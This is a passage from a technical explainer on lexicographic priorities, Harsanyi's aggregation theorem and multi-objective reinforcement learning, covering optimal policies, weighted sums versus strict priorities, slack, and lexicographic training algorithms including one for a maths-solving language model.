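| Max-min, Nash and Gini welfare of expected returns | independence, memorylessness | randomising |
| Expected Nash welfare | memorylessness | memory |

### What the axioms imply for optimal policies

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a finite lexicographic problem with discounting, like one with ordinary rewards, has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. The agent can find the best action in each state by comparing vectors of expected future reward lexicographically. This works without continuity because, under independence, replacing one possible continuation of a plan with a better one never makes the whole plan worse, and under memorylessness, the better continuation is the same whatever happened before.

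Constrained problems do not have this property. The best policy may have to randomise, and the right action in a state can depend on where else the agent might have started. Suppose the robot starts half the time at the usual junction, where it can choose a, b or c, and half the time at A's door, where it can only deliver to A. Deliveries at the door already give A an average of 0.5. If the constraint is that A receives at least 0.4, the robot no longer needs to mix a with b at the junction and should always pick b. A robot that puts A strictly first picks a at the junction with or without the split start.

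Max-min welfare of expected returns depends on the start in the same way. With the split start, the robot should always pick b at the junction, which gives both people 0.5, whereas the fair coin gives A 0.75 and B 0.25. Randomising can replace memory for any ordering that depends only on expected returns, even one that breaks memorylessness. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore searches over occupancy measures for Nash welfare of expected returns. In an example with one state and two actions, this means choosing the probability of one action.

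The split start also shows that an ordering can rank the same choices differently over time. Before the robot learns where it will start, picking b at the junction is best under max-min. Once the robot is there, b gives A nothing and the coin is better. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* rules out such reversals with the axiom that if one continuation is at least as good as another in every state that might come next, it should be at least as good now.

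Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, call a policy optimal only if it is best when judged from every history that can occur. They construct a complete and transitive ordering under which no policy is optimal in this sense. Max-min with the split start also has no optimal policy in this sense, though it has a policy that is best when judged from the start.

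They also prove that problems of fixed length have a deterministic optimal policy if preferences are complete, transitive and satisfy one half of independence. This half allows mixing each of two lotteries with the same third lottery to turn a strict preference into a tie, but not to reverse it. For example, a designer might rank every policy that could cause a crash below every policy that couldn't, and compare the risky ones only by the probability of a crash. Deliveries then stop mattering once a crash is possible, which breaks full independence but not this half. The result covers lexicographic orderings and expected Nash welfare, but the optimal policy may depend on the whole history.

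*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restricts independence in another way, applying it only to chance events in the environment and not to the agent's own randomising. An agent can then satisfy the axioms while receiving an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading its choices over several actions. Max-min still violates this restricted axiom, because the split start is a chance event in the environment. At the junction, max-min ranks a and b equally, but with the split start it ranks b above a.

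Randomising cannot replace memory under expected Nash welfare. With two deliveries, serving A and then B scores 1, while the best stationary policy chooses c twice and scores 0.64. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the gap grows with the number of users. First, one of $n$ users, picked at random, gets a reward of 1. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to each of the others. If the agent leaves out the user who already has a reward, everyone ends up with 1. Otherwise someone gets nothing and Nash welfare is 0. The state doesn't record who got the first reward, so every stationary policy, randomised or not, has an expected Nash welfare of $1/n$, while a policy that remembers can always get 1.

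The designer can supply this memory by adding each person's running total to the state. The reward for each step is then the resulting increase in Nash welfare. After a first delivery to A, for example, the robot earns 1 for serving B and 0 for serving A again. This reward is Markov in the enlarged environment, which needs a separate state for every combination of totals that can arise.

A larger state doesn't repair a failure of independence, though *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* overlooks this in its example about risk. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If its score is the mean return minus more than twice the variance, the best plan is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. The paper attributes the need for memory to a violation of the fifth axiom and proposes a larger state as the remedy. A larger state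 does let a stationary policy follow the plan, but penalising variance also breaks independence. If the score is the mean minus the variance, a certain return of 0 ties with a fair coin toss between 0 and 2, which has a mean and a variance of 1. Using another fair coin to choose between these two options gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75. The mixture therefore scores −0.25, which is worse than either option. No single reward can reproduce that ranking, however much of the past the state records.

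## What does Harsanyi's aggregation theorem prove?

The expected-utility axioms restrict a group's preferences more when the group must also respect its members' preferences. In the 1950s, economists generally agreed that social welfare should rise when someone gains and nobody loses, but they put no other restriction on its form. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that when preferences also cover lotteries, a few plausible assumptions imply that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

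Take a set of lotteries over outcomes, and suppose that each of $n$ individuals has preferences over them that satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Write $U_i(P)$ for individual $i$'s expected utility from lottery $P$. Suppose that the group's preferences over the same lotteries also satisfy the axioms, with expected utility $U_G(P)$. Finally, assume Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Then there are numbers $a_i$ and $b$ such that, for every lottery $P$,

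$$U_G(P)=\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,U_i(P)+b.$$

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) add in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that these numbers are unique exactly when no individual's utility equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. Harsanyi took the "group" preferences to be one person's judgements about what is best for society, and that person can be a robot's designer.

### Where each premise enters

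The linear algebra behind Skalse and Abate's theorem also proves Harsanyi's, but *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a derivation that is easier to follow. Ann and Bob are dividing fruit. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has utility $a$ for Ann, which means she is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. A strawberry has utility $s$ for Bob in the same sense. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.

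Now compare two uses of a fair coin:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so both are indifferent. By Pareto indifference, the group is too. Since the group maximises expected utility and two coconuts count as 0,

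$$\tfrac12 U_G(\text{apple, strawberry})=\tfrac12 U_G(\text{apple, coconut})+\tfrac12 U_G(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

The group's utility therefore splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. To find Ann's part, suppose Bob gets a coconut for certain. Ann is indifferent between an apple and her lottery over bananas and coconuts, and Bob doesn't care which she gets. By Pareto indifference, $U_G(\text{apple, coconut})$ equals $a$ times $w$, where $w$ is the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning gives $s$ times a constant $v$ for Bob. The total is $wa+vs$, a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

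A strict priority for A and Nash welfare of expected returns both depend only on the individuals' expected returns, so they satisfy Pareto indifference and violate only the expected-utility axioms. Expected Nash welfare satisfies those axioms but violates Pareto indifference. A fair coin flip between returns of (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives each person the same chances as one between (1, 0) and (0, 1), but expected Nash welfare is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second.

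The individuals' rationality also matters, because a group that always adopts the ranking of its only member will break any axiom the member breaks.

### Which Pareto condition fixes the signs?

Pareto indifference does not determine the direction of the group's preferences. A group that ranks every lottery in the opposite order to A satisfies it, since the group is indifferent whenever A is. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights requires an extra postulate. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers to allow negative weights, arguing that if everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the group may reasonably want the opposite of what the sociopath wants.

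| Condition on the group | Weights that represent its preferences |
|---|---|
| indifferent between $P$ and $Q$ whenever everyone is | may need to be negative |
| finds $P$ at least as good as $Q$ whenever everyone does | can all be non-negative |
| strong Pareto: Pareto indifference, and also strictly prefers $P$ when everyone finds it at least as good and someone finds it better | can all be positive |

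The table uses the word "can" because the weights may not be unique. Fleurbaey and Mongin give an example with a third person, C, whose utility always equals the sum of A's and B's. If the group adds up all three utilities, it satisfies strong Pareto. But $U_A+U_B+U_C$ is the same function as $3U_A+3U_B-U_C$, so the group's preferences can also be represented with a negative weight on C.

These weights apply to everything an individual cares about, including other people. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) distinguishes a person's utility from their self-regarding utility and points out that strong Pareto leads to a weighted sum of utilities, not of self-regarding utilities. Suppose A's utility is A's own return, and B's utility is B's own return plus half of A's. Adding the two utilities with equal weights then counts A's return one and a half times and B's once.

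### From lotteries to policies

Skalse and Abate name two differences between Harsanyi's theorem and theirs. As they state it, Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every probability distribution over them. In a sequential decision, the outcomes are histories. There may be infinitely many histories, and only some distributions over them come from a policy.

Fleurbaey and Mongin's version of the theorem allows infinitely many outcomes, so these are not a serious obstacle. The restriction to lotteries that policies can produce matters more, because Pareto indifference then applies to fewer pairs of lotteries. Suppose that a robot serves A or B at every step, and that the group's utility is 1 if the first two deliveries go to different people and 0 otherwise. If a stationary policy serves A with probability $p$ at each step, the group's expected utility is $2p(1-p)$. Different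 values of $p$ give A different expected returns, so A is never indifferent between two of these policies, and Pareto indifference holds trivially. The group also maximises expected utility, but it ties $p=0$ with $p=1$ and ranks $p=\tfrac12$ above both. No weighted sum of the two returns gives this ranking.

Harsanyi's conclusion holds again if policies may have memory. A robot that tosses a coin once and then serves the same person forever gives A and B the same expected returns as the policy with $p=\tfrac12$. The group's expected utility is 0 under one of these policies and 0.5 under the other, so it now violates Pareto indifference. In general, any lottery produced by mixing two history-dependent policies can also be produced by a single history-dependent policy, which is enough for the theorem to hold.

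Skalse and Abate consider only stationary policies, which lack this property. Their theorem still holds because they require the group's reward to be Markov. This means that only occupancy measures matter, and stationary policies can produce every mixture of occupancy measures.

Pitis restates Harsanyi's theorem for preferences over policies and concludes that the same weights apply in every state and under every policy. A designer who accepts the premises therefore can't have the robot give A's deliveries extra weight only when A has fallen behind.

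### Why the transformation has to be linear

Some machine-learning papers cite a different family of aggregation theorems, based on axioms that originate with the economist Gérard Debreu. In the version that Pitis describes, six axioms imply that the group's ranking has the form

$$\sum_i m(V_i),$$

where $V_i$ is individual $i$'s value and $m$ is an increasing function from a family that includes powers and the logarithm. This leaves room for a preference for equality. With the logarithm, for example, the sum ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does.

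Pitis drops the symmetry axiom from the Debreu-style theorem, so that weights can differ, and adds a monotonicity axiom to Harsanyi's, so that the weights are positive. The two results then differ only in $m$, which must be linear if the individual values and the group's value are all von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

To see what goes wrong otherwise, suppose that A ranks lotteries by expected return and that the choice doesn't affect B. A prefers an even chance of 1 or 4 to a certain 2.25, because the lottery's mean is 2.5. A group that adds up expected logarithms prefers the certain 2.25, because the average of log 1 and log 4 is log 2, so it overrules A on a choice that affects only A. If the group instead takes the logarithm of A's expected return, it agrees with A but violates independence.

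### Weights and comparisons between people

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. A von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has no natural zero or unit, so multiplying one person's utility by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use this freedom to build the weights into the individual scales, which turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the related point that no version of the theorem can guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility is meaningful in itself.

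In the delivery example, weights of (1, 1) tie options a and b. This treats A and B equally only if a delivery is worth as much to one as to the other, which we can't learn from their preferences over lotteries. Harsanyi acknowledged that even people with identical preferences over lotteries could have different levels of utility. He also accepted that value judgements might influence the weights, and that further postulates could prevent this only as far as comparisons of utility between people have an objective basis.

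Harsanyi had another argument, the impartial observer theorem, that does lead to equal weights. It concerns an observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and judges each position by the tastes of the person in it. This observer has to compare a good life by Ann's standards with a good life by Bob's, so the argument takes comparisons between people as an input. *Relative Utilitarianism*, a 1999 paper by Dhillon and Mertens, instead uses extra axioms to justify rescaling each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) extends this result.

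### Does the sum measure welfare?

Even with agreed weights, a sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote him as saying that these utilities have no meaning beyond predicting choices over lotteries, whereas classical utilitarians had an independent idea of how well off people are.

For example, suppose that welfare is measurable and that each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare, because they dislike risk. Welfare levels of (4, 0) have a higher total than (2.25, 1), at 4 against 3.25, but a lower total utility, at 2 against 2.5. Harsanyi's formula with equal weights therefore ranks (2.25, 1) higher, while classical utilitarianism ranks (4, 0) higher.

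John Weymark added in 1991 that the linear form depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Replacing every expected utility $U$ with $e^U$ turns the weighted sum into a weighted product that ranks all lotteries in the same way. The axioms concern only the ranking, so they give no reason to prefer the sum to the product.

One reply assumes that people can compare the sizes of gains and that these comparisons match their choices between lotteries. An even chance of $x$ or $y$ is then at least as good as an even chance of $z$ or $w$ exactly when the gain from $z$ to $x$ is at least as large as the gain from $y$ to $w$. Fleurbaey and Mongin find this reply consistent but question-begging, because it comes close to assuming that utility measures welfare.

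Their own answer starts with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare. They assume only that each person's welfare and von Neumann-Morgenstern utility rank outcomes in the same order, and that the utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. Let $z_i$ be person $i$'s welfare. An increasing function $f_i$ turns it into that person's utility, and another, $f$, turns total welfare into the utilitarian's utility. Harsanyi's theorem then requires, apart from a constant,

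$$f(z_1+\dots+z_n)=\sum_i b_i f_i(z_i).$$

Moving a unit of welfare from one person to another leaves the left side unchanged, so one person's term on the right must rise by as much as the other's falls, however much welfare each has. If welfare varies continuously and each person's can change independently, each term must be a straight-line function of that person's welfare, with the same slope for everyone. So welfare is itself a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's premises must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights can still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin concede is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

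The square-root example violates Fleurbaey and Mongin's assumption about extending the ranking. A utilitarian could respond by maximising expected total welfare, which satisfies the expected-utility axioms but overrides people's attitudes to risk. Someone who is indifferent between a certain welfare of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4 would get the gamble, because its expected welfare is 2. Fleurbaey and Mongin doubt that utilitarians would call their assumption irrelevant, but accept that one could reject it by rejecting the Pareto principle or the expected-utility axioms for groups. Their proof therefore answers Sen only for utilitarians who defer to people's attitudes to risk.

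Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, questions whether there was ever an independent measure of welfare to compare with. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was indeterminate between several numerical scales before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi could legitimately pick one scale and ask whether utilitarianism was true on it. On this view, Sen and Weymark's disagreement with Harsanyi is about what "well-being" means.

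In reinforcement learning, the designer usually chooses reward values without first asking how anyone ranks lotteries. A's return is a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for A only if A would rank lotteries by expected return. Someone who values a second delivery less than the first would not rank them this way if both deliveries earn the same reward. A weighted sum of returns could then violate Pareto indifference, even though it is a valid Markov reward.

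### Aggregation without the expected-utility axioms

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish two of Harsanyi's results that often go under the same name. His "social aggregation theorem" yields a weighted sum without assuming comparisons between people, while his "utilitarian theorem" assumes them and yields an unweighted sum. In a companion paper, *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019), they generalise the social aggregation theorem by dropping the continuity and completeness axioms.

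The 2020 paper also drops independence. It assumes a single ranking of individual prospects that applies to everyone, and this ranking supplies the comparisons between people. Three weak axioms related to Pareto and impartiality then determine the group's ranking. In effect, the group ranks lotteries as if it were one individual with an equal chance of being each person.

If the individual ranking violates independence, the resulting group ranking can look egalitarian. Suppose the individual ranking scores an even chance of two returns by giving weight 2/3 to the worse and 1/3 to the better. Option a, with returns (1, 0), amounts to an even chance of 1 or 0 and scores 1/3. Option c gives 0.4 for certain, so the group ranking places it above a, as does generalized Gini welfare with the same weights. But the coin toss between a and b also amounts to an even chance of 1 or 0, so it scores 1/3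 and ties with a and b. Generalized Gini welfare of expected returns ranks the coin toss first.

If the individual ranking satisfies independence, the group ranks lotteries by expected total utility. The utilities may be vectors rather than single numbers, because continuity and completeness can still fail. McCarthy and colleagues suggest reserving the word "utilitarian" for this case. They also show that independence for individuals is nearly equivalent to a stronger Pareto condition on the group, so someone who doubts independence but accepts that condition must still rank lotteries in almost the same way.

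## Can large weights replace strict priorities?

Harsanyi's premises rule out a strict priority, because a group that puts A first violates the continuity axiom. But a designer can approximate a strict priority with a weighted sum that puts a very large weight on A's return. In a given environment, a sum with a large enough weight has the same best policy as the strict priority and ranks all deterministic policies in the same order. No weight ranks all randomised policies correctly, though the mistakes shrink as the weight grows.

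### How large the weight has to be

Let $J_1$ have weight $W$ and $J_2$ have weight 1. Among finitely many deterministic policies, there is a smallest non-zero gap between values of $J_1$. Switching to a policy with a lower $J_1$ costs at least $W$ times this gap, and it gains at most the difference between the highest and lowest values of $J_2$. The weighted sum therefore reproduces the lexicographic ordering whenever

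$$W > \frac{\max J_2-\min J_2}{\text{smallest non-zero gap in } J_1}.$$

If two policies tie on $J_1$, the weighted sum ranks them by $J_2$, as it should.

In the delivery example, A's returns are 1, 0.4 and 0, so the smallest gap is 0.4. B's returns range from 0 to 1, so any weight on A above 1/0.4 = 2.5 is large enough. A smaller weight also works, because no pair of options combines the smallest gap in A with the full range of B. The hardest pair to rank correctly is c and b, where a gain of 0.4 in A comes with a loss of 0.6 in B, so any weight above 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 is enough.

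A weight above 1 on A makes option a the best, because switching from a to b or c never raises B by more than it lowers A. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses λ, a bound on this ratio of gain to loss, to measure how strongly objectives conflict when a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. With two objectives, any weight above λ on the higher-priority one gives the lexicographically best option the highest weighted sum.

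That option is still the best if the robot may randomise. The best policies for a weighted sum are those whose returns are the best corners of the polytope of returns, or mixtures of those corners. Once the weight is large enough to pick out the right corners, the only other optimal returns that randomising can add are mixtures of them.

With more objectives, each weight must be large enough for its objective to outweigh all lower-priority objectives combined. If four objectives each have a range of 1 and a smallest gap of 0.1, the formula gives weights of 1, just over 10, just over 110 and just over 1,210, from lowest priority to highest.

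The required weight also depends on the environment. Suppose the robot can deliver to B now or to A after $T$ steps, so that its options are $(0,1)$ and $(\gamma^T,0)$. For the robot to choose A, A's weight must exceed $\gamma^{-T}$, which grows exponentially with the delay. With $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is about 2.9 for ten steps, 194 for fifty and 37,600 for a hundred. Small probabilities can also require large weights. If an action lowers A's chance of a delivery by one in a million, a weight of a million may be necessary to prevent it.

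A designer who knows the environment can calculate a large enough weight. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. But no weight is safe if the designer has to choose it before knowing the environment. For example, a weight of 1,000 fails once A's delivery takes 66 steps.

### Why every weight misranks some randomised policies

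When the robot randomises, there is no smallest gap between returns on A, because shifting the probabilities slightly can change A's return by an arbitrarily small amount. Weights of (1, 0.5) rank the three deterministic options correctly but can misrank randomised policies. Choosing a with probability 0.4 and b otherwise yields (0.4, 0.6), which scores 0.70. Choosing a with probability 0.1 and c otherwise yields (0.46, 0.36), which scores 0.64 but is better under strict priority for A, because 0.46 is more than 0.4.

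As an earlier section showed, every positive weight on B fails on some such pair, and a weight of zero leaves ties on A unbroken. A larger weight on A only moves the mistake to a pair of policies that are closer on A. At $W=1000$, the weighted sum still misranks the pair if the second policy picks $a$ with probability below about 1 in 3,000.

These mistakes can be small enough to ignore. A weighted sum can misrank two policies only if their values of $J_1$ differ by no more than the range of $J_2$ divided by $W$, and the best policy for the weighted sum can lose no more of $J_1$ than that. At $W=1000$ in the delivery example, this limit is a thousandth of a delivery. To compute it, the designer needs an upper bound on the range of $J_2$ but not the smallest gap in $J_1$. Even a loss this small may be unacceptable for some objectives, for example if it adds 0.001 to the probability of a fatal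 crash.

### Utilities with several entries

The designer can keep the objectives in a vector instead of looking for a weight. By Hausner's 1954 theorem, as Shakerinava and colleagues state it, preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when each outcome can be given a utility vector $(u_1,\dots,u_d)$ such that the lottery with the lexicographically higher expected vector is always preferred. With $d=1$, this is ordinary expected utility.

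They allow only a finite $d$, which is enough for finitely many outcomes. Infinitely many outcomes can require infinitely many entries, for example if each extra delivery matters infinitely more than the one before.

The vector is unique up to a change from $u$ to $Au+b$, where $A$ is a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. With two entries, one can rescale each entry, shift it, and add any multiple of $u_1$ to $u_2$. This addition changes no ranking, because $u_2$ matters only when two lotteries have the same $u_1$.

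To extend the theorem to sequences, Shakerinava and colleagues add memorylessness, allowing for final steps after which nothing matters. For a step $t$ followed by a history $h$, they obtain

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\Gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is a reward vector and $\Gamma(t)$ is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. The matrix is lower triangular with a positive diagonal, or zero if the step is final. Its zeros above the diagonal stop future gains on a low priority from affecting a higher one. If the preferences also satisfy temporal γ-indifference, the matrix reduces to an ordinary discount factor.

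Hausner's theorem doesn't specify the number of entries in the utility vector. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough under an axiom called Safety First. Under this axiom, any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. If preferences among safe lotteries also satisfy continuity, the utility is $(-1,0)$ for the unsafe outcome and $(0,u')$ for a safe outcome with ordinary utility $u'$. The agent then compares lotteries by their probability of safety and, if those are equal, by their expected utility given safety.

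For a step that is neither unsafe nor final, the formula becomes

$$u(t\cdot h)=\bigl(u_1(h),\ (1+u_1(h))\,r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u_2(h)\bigr).$$

The term $1+u_1(h)$ is the probability that the rest of the history is safe. If a robot makes a delivery worth 2 and then has a 10% chance of crashing, the delivery counts as $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Every history with a crash is equally bad, so a delivery made before a crash is worth nothing. A diagonal matrix, which has a separate discount factor for each objective, would still count that delivery.

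The earlier result that discounted lexicographic problems have a deterministic stationary optimal policy assumes that all the diagonal entries are below 1. It does not apply directly to the safety formula, whose first diagonal entry is 1 because the probability of a crash is not discounted. If the task has a fixed length, working backwards from the end gives a deterministic policy that depends on the current state and the time left.

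Shakerinava and colleagues also compare a strict priority with a penalty and a constraint, using an agent that has to get past an unsafe region to reach a target. In their illustration, the penalty produces a shorter path through the region, while the lexicographic ordering produces a path around it. A constraint that allows no risk gives the same safe path. But if every path carries some risk, no path satisfies that constraint, whereas the lexicographic ordering still selects the safest path.

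### Algorithms that keep the priorities separate

Value iteration is a standard way to plan in a known environment. It repeatedly updates the value of each action, adding the immediate reward to the value of acting well afterwards, until the values settle. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, introduced a lexicographic version, and Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, set out a similar procedure:

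1. Compute the value of every action for the first objective.
2. In each state, keep only the actions whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best.
3. Repeat for the next objective, using only the remaining actions in every state.

With $\varepsilon=0$, only exact ties survive. In the delivery example, the first pass leaves only a, so the second pass has nothing to decide.

If the agent does not know the environment, it has to estimate these values from experience. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) adapts Q-learning, a standard method for this. Actions that truly tie will rarely have identical estimates, so the algorithm keeps every action whose estimate is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best. Skalse and colleagues prove that it converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state,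 the learning rates shrink suitably, and $\tau$ is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of two actions. As printed, the last condition cannot be met when two actions tie exactly, which is when the second objective matters, so it should presumably refer to the smallest non-zero gap.

The designer therefore needs the same kind of information as when choosing a large weight. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this gap is generally unknown in advance, so they also prove a guarantee for any $\tau$. In the limit, the agent falls short of the lexicographic optimum by at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$ on each of the first two objectives. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.01$, the bound is 0.1.

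Comparing every action is impractical when actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints. Policy-gradient methods avoid this by adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. The version by Skalse and colleagues improves each objective while requiring the higher priorities to stay close to the levels already reached. It enforces these requirements with multipliers, so each update follows a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients. The algorithm adjusts the weights during training, so the designer doesn't have to calculate them.

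*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses projection instead. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in which that objective rises fastest. To improve the lowest priority, $M$, the algorithm finds the direction $d$ closest to $g_M$ that satisfies $g_i\cdot d\ge 0$ for every $i$. For example, if $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$, following $g_2$ would lower the first objective. The projection removes the conflicting part and gives $d=(0,1)$, which improves the second objective and, for a small enough step, leaves the first almost unchanged.

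But protecting the first objective does not improve it. Qiu and colleagues therefore pick a priority level at random for each update and ignore everything below it, so that each objective gets an equal share of the training. They compute the projection with Dykstra's algorithm, an iterative method. With one goal and two constraints, it took 0.93 milliseconds per projection, compared with 18.3 for the fastest general-purpose solver they tried. With a hundred goals, it was no faster than that solver.

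The main experiment uses a simulated agent on a square map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's first priority is to stay on the map, its second is to avoid the obstacle and its third is to reach the goal. Each method was trained for a million steps with ten random seeds. The table gives average returns. A return of 0 for the obstacle means the agent never entered it.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
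|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu's projection method | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues' policy gradient | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| Qiu and colleagues, without random priority levels | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| Qiu and colleagues, full method | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and it lost much of the goal reward by doing so. In a version with two goals, it earned 587 for the first-priority goal and 459 for the other. With the priorities swapped, it earned 591 and 426. Without random priority levels, the agent earned more from the lower-priority goal in both cases.

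Yet a strict lexicographic comparison of the averages in the table puts the full method last, because 98 is less than 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover exploration noise and count the first task as complete. A similar problem arises in their test with a simulated humanoid, which should stay upright first, move forward second and save effort third. Over five seeds, their method scored 543 for staying upright, against 571 for a standard policy-gradient method with default weights. It did better on the two lower priorities, and the totals were almost equal, at 624 and 620. The difference on the first priority is within the variation between seeds, but the result is no evidence that their method protected that priority better. The test also does not show whether larger weights would have worked.

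### Priorities in training a language model

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, tested a larger weight on a language model that solves maths problems. They want correct answers first, good reasoning second and short answers third. They train two specialists from one model with about 30 billion parameters, the first in correctness and reasoning and the second in conciseness. A student model then writes its own answers and learns to imitate one specialist on each. It learns from the first if the answer is wrong or poorly reasoned, and from the second if the answer passes those checks but is too long compared with the student's other attempts. A projection step removes any part of the correction that conflicts with a higher-priority specialist.

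The models were tested on three maths competitions, with 50 answers per problem. The original model was 71.1% accurate. Training it on an equally weighted sum of the rewards cut the average answer from about 16,300 tokens (pieces of text) to 6,200, but lowered accuracy to 55.9%. Raising the weight on correctness to 25 brought accuracy back to 70.0%, still slightly below the original model's. The student model trained with priorities reached 74.5%.

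This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priorities, because the student learned from specialists while the weighted-sum models learned directly from rewards. A control in which the student imitated a randomly chosen specialist tests the priorities better. That student retained 30% of the specialist's accuracy gain, compared with 95% when the choice followed the priorities, even without the projection step.

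Training for conciseness, the lowest priority, added little. The student achieved 47% of the available gain in conciseness, but the specialist in correctness and reasoning already had 39% without any training for short answers. With five objectives and four specialists, the student kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning but scored slightly below the original model on verification and efficiency, the third and fourth priorities. Jang and colleagues call their method a heuristic and warn that strict priorities can leave the later specialists with too little training.

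### What if exact ties are rare?

A lower-priority objective affects the choice only when policies tie on all the higher ones. If returns can take any value, exact ties among the best policies are rare, so the first objective usually determines the choice alone. In *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray and Zilberstein consider a car that should minimise travel time and also drive itself for as long as possible. If travel time has strict priority, the car takes a route that saves one second even if the driver has to steer the whole way.

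Finite data can't establish that two options tie exactly, either. One algorithm by Xue and colleagues needs the number of tied options at each priority level as an input.

Ties are more common if the first objective has only a few possible values, such as correct or incorrect for an answer. A designer can also create ties by setting a target. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) describes an approach that replaces each higher-priority value with $\min(Q_i,t_i)$, where $Q_i$ is the expected future return for objective $i$ and $t_i$ is its target. All actions that reach the target then tie. The designer has to know a sensible target, and the agent may fail to account for rewards it has already received, because $Q_i$ counts only future rewards. Dornheim notes that the approach works only if the task ends and the rewards for the capped objectives arrive at the end.

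The more common remedy is slack, which lets a higher priority fall short of its best value by a fixed amount. Wray and colleagues introduced it because a strict ordering can rule out a large saving in cost that carries minimal risk. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use slack to reduce the harmful side effects of an agent's main task.

Slack can lead to cycles if it applies to each pair of options separately. Suppose the slack is 1, so the second objective decides whenever returns on the first differ by no more than 1. Then (0, 3) beats (0.8, 2), and (0.8, 2) beats (1.6, 1). But (1.6, 1) beats (0, 3), because their returns on the first objective differ by more than 1. Since each option loses to another, no reward can reproduce this ranking.

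Measuring slack from the best available value, as the algorithms above do, avoids the cycle, but the choice between two options can then depend on whether a third is available. With all three options, the best first return is 1.6, so only (0.8, 2) and (1.6, 1) are close enough, and the agent chooses (0.8, 2). If (1.6, 1) becomes unavailable, the best first return drops to 0.8. Now (0, 3) is also close enough, and the agent chooses it. Removing an option the agent had not chosen has lowered its first return from 0.8 to 0.

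Slack measured this way amounts to a constraint. In the delivery example, a slack of 0.6 on A's return means that A must receive at least 0.4, and the best policy is again to pick a with probability 0.4 and b otherwise. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a converse result by Pineda and colleagues, that a constrained problem can be turned into a sequence of lexicographic problems with slack. The designer can thus still state the objectives as priorities, but the ordering violates independence, and the best policy may have to randomise.

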